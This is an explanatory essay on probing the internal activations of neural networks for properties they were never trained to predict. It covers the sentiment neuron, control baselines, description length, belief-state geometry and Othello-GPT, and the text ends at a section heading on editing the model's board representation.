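# Finding capabilities a model was never trained for by probing its representations

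## What a probe is, and what counts as knowledge outside the training objective

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI trained a neural network only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. They gave it no sentiment labels, but found that one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable.

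A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property, such as sentiment or the depth of an object in a photograph, from the numbers a larger network computes internally. Researchers have used probes to find board positions inside models trained only on lists of moves, and to find a direction that separates true from false statements inside language models. These results interest people who must judge what an AI system can do, because they otherwise have only its outputs to examine.

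### The probing procedure

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored values called weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, which we can treat as a vector, h, with one entry per unit. Training adjusts the weights to improve a single score, the training objective. For a language model, this is usually the probability the model gives to the character or word fragment that comes next. The objective does not specify what any activation should represent.

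Probing leaves the weights alone, so researchers speak of "frozen features". The steps are these:

1. Choose a property and collect inputs together with their correct labels, for instance a few thousand reviews marked positive or negative.
2. Run each input through the frozen network and store the activation vector at one chosen layer. With text one also has to choose a position, often the last character or word.
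3. Attach the label to each stored vector, and set some of the pairs aside.
4. Train the probe on the remaining pairs to predict the label from the vector alone.
5. Test it on the pairs set aside, which it has never met.

If the probe does well in the last step, the property is decodable: this kind of probe can recover it from the activations.

A probe's score depends on the probe, the probe's data, the original model and the original model's data, as Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Belinkov asks how to interpret a score of 87.8, which can't be called high or low without a comparison. Careful studies therefore also probe an untrained copy of the network or train the same probe on arbitrary labels. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, likewise hold that a claim about what a network represents is well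 defined only for a named model, layer, property and data set. In their example, simple arithmetic on one well-known set of word vectors (lists of numbers that each stand for a single word) solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

### A linear probe worked by hand

The commonest probe is linear. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight per unit, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, b is a constant, and the sigmoid converts the result to a probability p between 0 and 1. Each labelled example has y = 1 if it is positive and y = 0 if it is negative. After each example, training changes w by a small multiple of (y − p)h and b by the same multiple of (y − p). Confident mistakes therefore change the probe much more than confident correct predictions, which barely change it.

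Suppose that a layer has only two units and that training has settled on w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Four held-out reviews give these results:

| Review | True label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| B | positive | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| C | negative | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.2 | 0.23 |
| D | negative | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.4 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

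Accuracy is the share of correct answers. With the cut-off at p = 0.5, the probe gets A, C and D right and B wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. AUROC, the other common measure, does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positive review scores higher in all four such pairs (A with C, A with D, B with C, B with D), so the AUROC is 1. Moving the cut-off to 0.3 would raise accuracy to 100%. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the ranking is perfectly reversed. AUROC is also less misleading when most examples have the same label. If nine reviews in ten are positive, a probe that gives every review the same high score has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

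Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it each vector lies. This does not work for some properties. If the positive examples sat in the middle of a line and the negative ones at both ends, no single cut would separate them. Lee and colleagues list real cases of curved geometry: some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and some represent numbers on a spiral.

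A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, can follow such shapes, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Belinkov reports evidence that nonlinear probes are more prone to memorise their training labels, and an opposing argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. I think the two sides disagree mostly because they are asking different questions.

 

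A complex probe tells an experimenter how much information is there, and a linear probe how much of it lies ready to hand.

### Learned, emergent and causal

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned anything beyond its training objective. The information might already have been in the input, or the training task might have required it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns these two concerns into exact conditions.

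The definition begins with a world W and an observation function α that turns states of the world into inputs X. The network maps inputs to outputs Y, and cutting it at any layer gives a first part f₁, from inputs to activations Z, and a second part f₂, from activations to outputs. The function φ gives the value of the property in each state w of the world, such as a human reader's verdict on a reviewer's mood. The activations contain the property if some simple function g, the probe, satisfies g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least to a good approximation. The experimenter has to fix in advance which functions count as simple, perhaps linear functions or reading off a single unit, because without that restriction almost anything would qualify.

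Three further conditions rule out the dull cases.

- The property is *learned* if no equally simple function h reads it directly from the input, that is, if no such h satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)).
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function reads it from the output, so that no such h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z). The word has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly during training.
- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. Writing h now for the function that extracts the aspect, and φ₂ for the dependence, the condition is h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)), where the aspect must actually vary. If the property fixes the entire output, it is causally complete.

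An experimenter tests the causal condition by intervention, which means changing the activations during a run and observing the output. If the output changes as expected, the model uses the property.

The learned condition is stricter than it looks, because a network's input may already contain the information a probe finds. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear maps of social and geographical facts, so a network that receives such counts need not have worked out those maps itself. Their other example, from dynamical systems theory, is that a series of single readings from a system with n dimensions generally contains a faithful image of the whole system when the readings are combined 2n + 1 at a time.

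### The sentiment neuron

The review network was an LSTM, a type that reads text in order and updates its internal state after every character. Training took about a month and consisted of a single pass through more than 82 million reviews. Radford and colleagues then froze the network, ran labelled reviews through it and trained a linear probe on its final state, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement, reports that the probe used surprisingly few units and that one of them carried most of the signal. On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on that unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

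Li and colleagues take single coordinates as the simple functions for this case. No single character of a review reveals its sentiment, so by that standard the network learned sentiment. The case is less clear if the input is represented as counts of words and short phrases. A classifier built on runs of up to three words scored 91.87% on the same film reviews. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier over the 500,000 most frequent phrases beat the network's features by 95.64% to 95.22%. Sentiment was therefore already easy to extract from the text, and the network's contribution was to represent it in a single number.

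The argument for calling the model's knowledge of sentiment emergent is that sentiment should not be easy to read from the output, a set of probabilities for the next character. After "I bought this for my", those probabilities should be much the same in a glowing review and a bitter one, so a simple function of them should not reveal which it is. Radford and colleagues did not report testing this with a probe of the outputs. Emergent knowledge can still be relevant to the objective, and they suspected that the sentiment unit arose because sentiment helps predict what a reviewer will write next.

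An experiment by Radford and colleagues bears on the causal condition. They had the network generate reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1 throughout (Li and colleagues, retelling this, give the values as one and zero). At 1 the network produced praise, and at −1 it produced mainly complaints, with some kind sentences among them. The published evidence is a page of samples with no success rate, but the effect is clear from the samples. The property is therefore causal for the tone of the text but far from causally complete, because the unit does not determine which character comes next.

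Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) raised doubts about the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They removed it from the probe's inputs and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the IMDB reviews and rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They also trained 1,000 probes on the Treebank sentences, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone.

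Donnelly and Roegiest's result is good evidence against Radford and colleagues' suggestion that one unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. The other units hold plenty of it too. The result doesn't show that the network makes no use of the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the probe's input, not from the running network. For the same reason, it doesn't change the findings of the generation experiment. Li and colleagues consider the results unclear but still use the example.

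A different test by Donnelly and Roegiest seems to me the more damaging one.

Adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence reduced the accuracy of a probe on the network's final state, with all units included, from 91.76% to 52.17%. One word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. A probe on the average state over the whole text still reached 89.13% on the altered Treebank sentences. The final state apparently reflects the sentiment of the latest words more than that of the whole review. Radford and colleagues had themselves described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment, so the name "sentiment neuron" overstates what it represents.

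Later work has moved from single units to directions in activation space. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that, in a range of larger language models, one direction captures most of the distinction between positive and negative sentiment. Intervening on that direction confirmed that the models' outputs depend on it.

### Four claims that a probe result can seem to support

Writers on probing often conflate four claims that each need separate evidence: that the information is present in the activations, that the model computed it, that the model uses it, and that the model can perform a task with it.

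A probe that is accurate on held-out inputs shows that a property is present in the activations, but does not by itself show that the model computed it. In any network, activations are a fixed function of the input, so a probe of unlimited power could always do at least as well on the raw input. Saying that a model computed a property can therefore only mean that its layers made the property easier to read, which the learned condition checks.

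A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, and it can fail to decode information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. These models split an image into patches and keep a separate activation vector, called a token, for each patch.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that a probe could read the number of objects in an image from the final-layer tokens lying on those objects, but swapping in tokens from another image didn't change the model's answer. The same swap in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. These results suggest that an experimenter using only a probe would have looked in the wrong layer for the tokens that affect the answer.

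Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between forming a representation and using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates causal relevance from causal role. Showing that a component matters doesn't establish what it does. The size of the effect from damaging a component can also be misleading, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate.

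A model can fail at a task even when its activations contain the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) collected trials on which a language model had picked the wrong value from a set of candidates, and trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations from those trials. In one setting, the probe identified the right value with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times chance. The paper interprets this as evidence that the information was "present but not used".

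When a model answers incorrectly, it may be too strong to say that it did not use the relevant information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small counterexample, a model that always outputs the first of two answers even though its internal score for the second varies exactly with which answer is correct. The information reaches the scores but never changes the answer, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show how far through the model the information got.

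A system can also perform well without having the property. Li and colleagues mention a program that perfectly predicts every next position in noughts and crosses by using a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that the program has a model of the game.

### Capabilities, and the trouble with "never trained for"

A capability is something a model can do when given a task under stated conditions. A capability evaluation gives a model such tasks and scores the results, often to find out whether the model could do something dangerous. Elicitation is whatever evaluators do to bring out a model's full ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition, which includes further training, better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and access to tools.

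A probe extracts information using labels that the experimenter supplied. In the trials where the probe reached 0.739, the model's own answer was wrong every time, but a person using both the model and the probe could usually have identified the right value.

The phrase "never trained for" is easy to apply to the review network, which had one objective, one training stage and a known body of text. It can rarely be applied to today's large models. Their training text is broad enough to include worked examples of most tasks a researcher might think of, quite possibly with the labels attached. After learning to predict text, they also go through further training stages with other objectives, such as imitating good answers or earning a reward for correct ones. Outsiders usually cannot check what this training included. Wan, Klyman and Maslej (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency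 Index*, scored developers on how much they disclose and found that the average had dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about training data.

The emergent condition partly avoids this problem, because it compares activations with outputs and doesn't require access to the training data. But whether a chatbot meets the condition depends on the prompt. If a user asks whether a review is positive, the correct output is a sentiment label, so it is no surprise to find sentiment in the activations. To show that a model represents something it wasn't asked about, an experimenter has to take the activations from text that doesn't raise the question.

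## Theory and controls: what an accurate probe implies

To predict the next token (a character or word fragment) well, a language model may have to work out things the text never states. This happens when the data come from a process with a hidden state.

### Tracking a hidden state

Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B, and prints a 0 or a 1 at every step. In state A it prints 1 with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.1. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the symbols can hold a belief b, the probability that the machine is now in state A. The best forecast follows from b alone:

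P(next symbol is 1) = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b.

Each new symbol changes the belief in two steps. Bayes' rule turns b into q = 0.9b / (0.1 + 0.8b) after a 1, or into q = 0.1b / (0.9 − 0.8b) after a 0. The machine may then have switched, so the new belief is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). Starting from b = 0.5, two short sequences give these values:

| Symbols so far | Belief b | Forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
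| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0, 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Both sequences end with two 1s and one 0, but the best forecasts are 0.47 and 0.78, so the observer needs more than symbol counts. Once the observer has the belief, the earlier symbols add nothing to the forecast. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state this way, as a summary of the history that supports the same predictions about the future as the whole history.

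Computing b therefore helps a network predict this machine's output, even though b is not a training target. Finding b in the activations would still not make it emergent in the sense defined earlier, because the forecast is 0.1 + 0.8b, which makes b a linear function of the output. An emergent belief requires a process in which different beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones.

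Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested processes of both kinds. They used small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For any number of hidden states, the belief update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η lists the probability of each state, T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another while printing symbol x, and **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The researchers computed the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear regression from the activations to it.

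In one process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations of the last layer reproduced that fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input. However, the next-token predictions had much the same geometry, as they did for the two-state machine.

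The other process outputs two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which give the same best next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs in the activations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. R² is the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that a transformer can represent more about the future than its next-token prediction shows.

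Those processes are tiny artificial languages. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations, at every token, in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same from token to token and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text. A linear probe on the transformer's best layer predicted an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, who knew the whole set-up.

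A control model trained on text in which the hidden variable could jump to any of the other seven directions reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from detecting the traces each direction leaves in the text, and only about 0.08 came from learning the ring.

### Why beliefs and other properties might lie along directions

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose that a linear probe can read such properties because of how transformers are built. A transformer uses linear maps in two important steps, when attention copies information between tokens and when the final step converts activations into a score for each possible token. A linear map that reads a property computes a weighted sum w·h of the activations h, with the same w in every context. It responds only to the part of h that lies along w, so a property that the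 network reads in this way must lie along one or a few fixed directions.

The argument applies only to properties that the network reads linearly, and it doesn't show how many there are. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, which could use properties that are represented nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues note a similar gap in earlier proofs of linearity, which cover only the last layer, though researchers cite them to support probing middle layers.

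### Information that the input already held

Theory thus gives some reason to expect accurate probes on trained networks, but also reasons to expect them on networks that have learned nothing of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still advises researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

The most sweeping objection comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

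I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations R. Processing cannot create information, so for a sentence S and any function f,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)).

If f never maps two different sentences to the same activations, it can in principle be reversed, so the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, almost certainly meets this condition, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. An encrypted copy of the sentence also holds all of this information, because encryption can be reversed.

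The earlier argument for complex probes rests on this, which also implies that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the network. The paper's measurements suggest a way to avoid this conclusion. English part-of-speech labels carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, left 0.39. In Basque, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe left 0.29, which would mean that BERT held less information than the word alone. The inequality rules that out, so the Basque estimate must reflect a probe that learned too little from its training data.

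Real probes therefore partly measure how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of that ease. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) attributes the clash with intuition to classical information theory, which defines information by the true distribution of the data. Under that definition, neither more training examples nor better processing can add information, though both matter a great deal to any system that has to learn.

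### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe can also succeed through sheer freedom. Suppose an experimenter has n labelled activation vectors h₁, …, hₙ in d dimensions and wants the probe to give each a chosen score tᵢ, say +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. That means solving n equations,

w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ,

with d + 1 unknowns, the d entries of w and the constant b. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no point lies in the flat space spanned by the others), a solution exists whatever the labels are.

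A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,097 parameters, so with only 1,000 training statements it can fit labels chosen by coin toss as perfectly as the correct ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the layer represents what the labels describe. A perfect fit is guaranteed only up to 4,097 statements, but a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points in general position.

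Testing on held-out statements exposes the coin-toss probe, which will score about 50%, but it helps less with two other problems. An experimenter who tries many layers on 200 held-out statements and reports the best one will exceed 50% by luck, since chance alone moves each score by about 3.5 points. The more serious problem is that held-out statements usually come from the same source as the training statements and share their quirks. If the true statements in a collection tend to be shorter, a probe that detects length will score well on the held-out statements too.

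*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes attempts by several research groups to tell from a model whether particular texts were in its training data. On some widely used test collections, a classifier that did not use the model did this well, because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods and differed in topic and style. A probe can therefore score highly on those collections without detecting any memory of the texts.

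### When past observations contain the state

Li and colleagues' point that 2n + 1 successive readings generally capture the state of an n-dimensional system follows from Takens's theorem, which *Topological State Space Inference for Dynamical Systems* (2025) states for systems that evolve by a fixed smooth rule. As *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) explains, "generally" here means that some measurements fail, but an arbitrarily small change to any of them gives one that works.

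*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives an example simple enough to solve by hand. A point turns around the origin by the same angle at every step, and the observer sees only its horizontal coordinate. Choose an angle with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8. If the point starts at (1, 2), the first reading is 1 and the second is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. The observer can then recover the unseen vertical coordinate:

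(0.6 × first reading − second reading) / 0.8 = (0.6 + 1) / 0.8 = 2.

One reading cannot determine the vertical coordinate, since (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same reading, but two readings give the complete state through a linear formula. So a network that receives both readings has not learned the vertical coordinate in the sense defined earlier, however accurately a linear probe finds it in the activations. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (2024) observes that transformers are generally in this position, since they work on a whole history of observations at once.

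The objection has limits because the theorem guarantees that a map from readings to state exists but, as *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) points out, gives no information about the map's form. The map is often nonlinear and hard to find, and in those cases a network that represents the state along directions has made it easier to recover than it was from the raw readings. An experimenter can check this by training the same probe on the same window of raw observations and comparing its accuracy.

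### The random-network baseline

An untrained copy of a network has the same layers but random weights, so its activations scramble the input without having learned anything. The comparison is

gain from training = accuracy on the trained network − accuracy on the untrained copy.

Untrained networks can be strong baselines for linear probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of hidden coordinates through fixed random functions and then through an untrained network. A linear regression recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The paper also proves that, with enough random features, a linear readout exists for a broad class of properties.

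Experimenters must also decide how much of the network to randomise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) studied ELMo, an early language model, and randomised everything above its word vectors. Probes for parts of speech were 97.8% accurate on the trained model and 95.7% on the partly randomised one. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) randomised all the weights of the language model GPT-2, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 89.56% to 38.84%. The models and probes differ, but one likely reason for the much larger gap is that Voita and Titov's baseline kept the trained word vectors, which gave 91.3% accuracy on their own.

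Kutluozen and colleagues suggest reversing the regression as a further test. Instead of predicting the property z from the activations f, one predicts the activations from the property and measures how much of their variation it explains:

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖².

In a simulation with 1,024 units, the ordinary R² was close to 1 for both a trained and an untrained network. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for the trained one, whose training strongly penalized large weights. A high reverse R² shows that the property dominates the activations, but a low one is harder to interpret because a large language model presumably represents thousands of properties, each of which can account for only a small share of the variation in the activations.

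### Control tasks and selectivity

A random network tests what training contributed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know what the probe contributed. For every distinct word in a collection of English sentences, they drew a part-of-speech tag at random and gave it to each occurrence of that word. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They define

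selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, three probes gave these results, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All the scores come from held-out sentences. Memorising tags still raised these scores because most words in the held-out sentences had also occurred in the training sentences. The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the arbitrary one, so its extra power helped almost entirely with memorising.

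Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe on both the real task and the control task.

The method suits properties of single words. Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend the method to whole sentences, and the 1,000 statements show the difficulty. If every statement is different, a probe trained on random labels scores 50% on new ones, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes networks that model physical environments, uses a shuffled-label control with the same limitation. A probe trained on shuffled targets can do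 little better on new data than predict the average, so beating it rules out little more than guessing.

There are objections even for single words. Pimentel and colleagues ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, given that people learn words by memorising them. *Probing via Prompting* raises a more practical problem. Its method uses no separate probe: it trains a string of artificial tokens which, placed before the text, gets GPT-2 itself to output the label. Compared with a linear probe, the results were:

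| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

The prompt is much the worse method by selectivity, because it learns arbitrary tags so well, but the better one by the random-network baseline, because it learns almost nothing from an untrained model (always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58%). The two controls give opposite rankings because accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as the probe. The prompt's accuracy on random tags fell from 74.48% with the trained GPT-2 to 7.66% with the untrained one. A trained model represents which word it is reading, and any method that can use that information scores higher on a control task. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing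 between linear and nonlinear probes on one layer, but a poor one for comparing very different methods or models.

### Description length

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort of reaching it. Imagine that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending a label to which the receiver's probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. In the *online* version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any probe, both people train the same probe on them, and they use it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

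L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations),

where the sum runs over all later labels and each p comes from a probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Sending the labels for 1,000 true-or-false statements without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose we send the first 100 labels this way, using 100 bits, and then train a probe on them. If the probe assigns probability 0.8 to each correct label among the next 300, these take 0.32 bits each, or 97 in all. If the retrained probe assigns 0.95 to each correct label among the last 600, these take 44 bits. The total is 241 bits. Coin-toss labels would take about 1,000 bits, because training doesn't help to predict them.

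On ELMo's first layer, real part-of-speech tags took 85 kilobits to encode and random ones took 470, while the probe's accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%. These figures use a second version of the code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, but the online version gave similar results. The clearest case came from the word vectors below that layer, where the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Description length still ranked them correctly, at 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. It was also stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy ranked them incorrectly in eight.

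Description length does not help if the labels follow some irrelevant feature of the text. For example, if true statements are reliably shorter than false ones, a probe can compress the labels very efficiently by using statement length.

### A probe on surface features

The remedy for irrelevant features is to train a classifier on them directly and ask what the activations add:

excess = accuracy on activations − accuracy of the best surface classifier.

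Braun requires the strongest possible surface classifier, because a probe's excess accuracy over a weak one is uninformative. Braun's classifier for contamination (whether a model saw a test's questions during training) combines text length, punctuation, short runs of characters, averaged word vectors and how predictable each text is to a different language model. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a classifier of unlimited power could recover anything the text determines. "Surface" therefore has to mean a class of features fixed in advance.

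Even then, subtracting a surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can mislead. In Braun's simulations without any contamination, a surface classifier with 96 features, as many as the simulated activations had, was right 65.2% of the time. One with 1,200 features was right only 57.0% of the time, because it had more features to fit with the same number of examples. A probe of the activations that was right 65.2% of the time would therefore show no excess over the smaller classifier but a spurious excess of 8.2 points over the larger one. When Braun tested for the largest excess at any layer, the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to nearly 99%.

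Braun's revised method measures how accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the change expected from surface features alone. This worked in simulations, but on real models the estimate of the expected change varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the statistic did under shuffled labels. Allowing for this raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun found no contamination with this method, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

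Braun's results support removing surface differences from the data rather than subtracting them afterwards. The cleanest way to do this is to split one pool of items at random before training and train the model on only one half. This requires control over the training, but researchers without it can at least match the two groups and confirm that a surface classifier fails to separate them.

### What a failed probe shows

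Early studies often took low probe accuracy to mean that a network did not represent a property, and Belinkov quotes several that said so. Several of the results above show why this inference is weak. In the process with 36 beliefs, Shai and colleagues failed to find the belief geometry in the last layer but found it when they joined the activations of all layers. In Basque, the BERT probe fell short although the information was certainly there. The choice of labels can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes on a model of the board game Othello did poorly at telling black pieces from white but almost perfectly at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

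Saurez and colleagues found an even starker failure when testing their account of linearity. They trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers in arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and replaced its usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The network got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Anyone relying on the probe in the other runs would have badly underestimated what the network could do.

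A probe's failure is stronger evidence that a property is absent if the experimenter can show that the probe would have detected it. One way is to run the same probe on a network known to have the property. Jerpelea's probe predicted beliefs poorly from a transformer trained on text without the planted variable. That failure is informative because the probe succeeded on the transformer trained on text with the variable. Another way is to plant signals of known strength and find the weakest one the probe can detect. Braun proposes this for contamination, by training models on the same test items once, twice, four times and so on up to 32. A negative result would then rule out exposure above the detectable level, but not below it.

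## Game-playing models, where the true state can be computed

When a network receives only the moves of a board game, a short program can replay those moves and compute the exact board at every point. This gives an experimenter who probes for the board an unlimited supply of correct labels, which no program can provide for something like a reviewer's mood. The experimenter also knows in advance what an intervention should do, because changing one piece changes which moves are legal, and the same program can list them.

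### Othello-GPT

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, one with black discs and the other with white. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on Othello games written as lists of squares. It has eight layers with 512 activations per move, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill (the four central squares start full). The input does not show which squares are neighbours, what colour a disc is, or that there is a board. The model was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves were random, the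 best prediction gives every legal move equal probability, and knowing good strategy does not improve it.

On new games, the model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Another copy, trained on about 140,000 championship games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model had simply memorised games. They generated another 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on these games had an error rate of 0.02%, although none of the test sequences appeared in its training data. Some test boards may still have occurred in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the model receives only the moves, not the boards.

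The probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer, in per cent:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe's error never fell below 20%, only a little better than on the untrained network. The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. The nonlinear probe could not compute the colours from scrambled moves alone, so most of the information it decoded must have come from training. This applies only to the colours, because whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves and so is not learned in the sense defined earlier.

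### Editing the board inside the model

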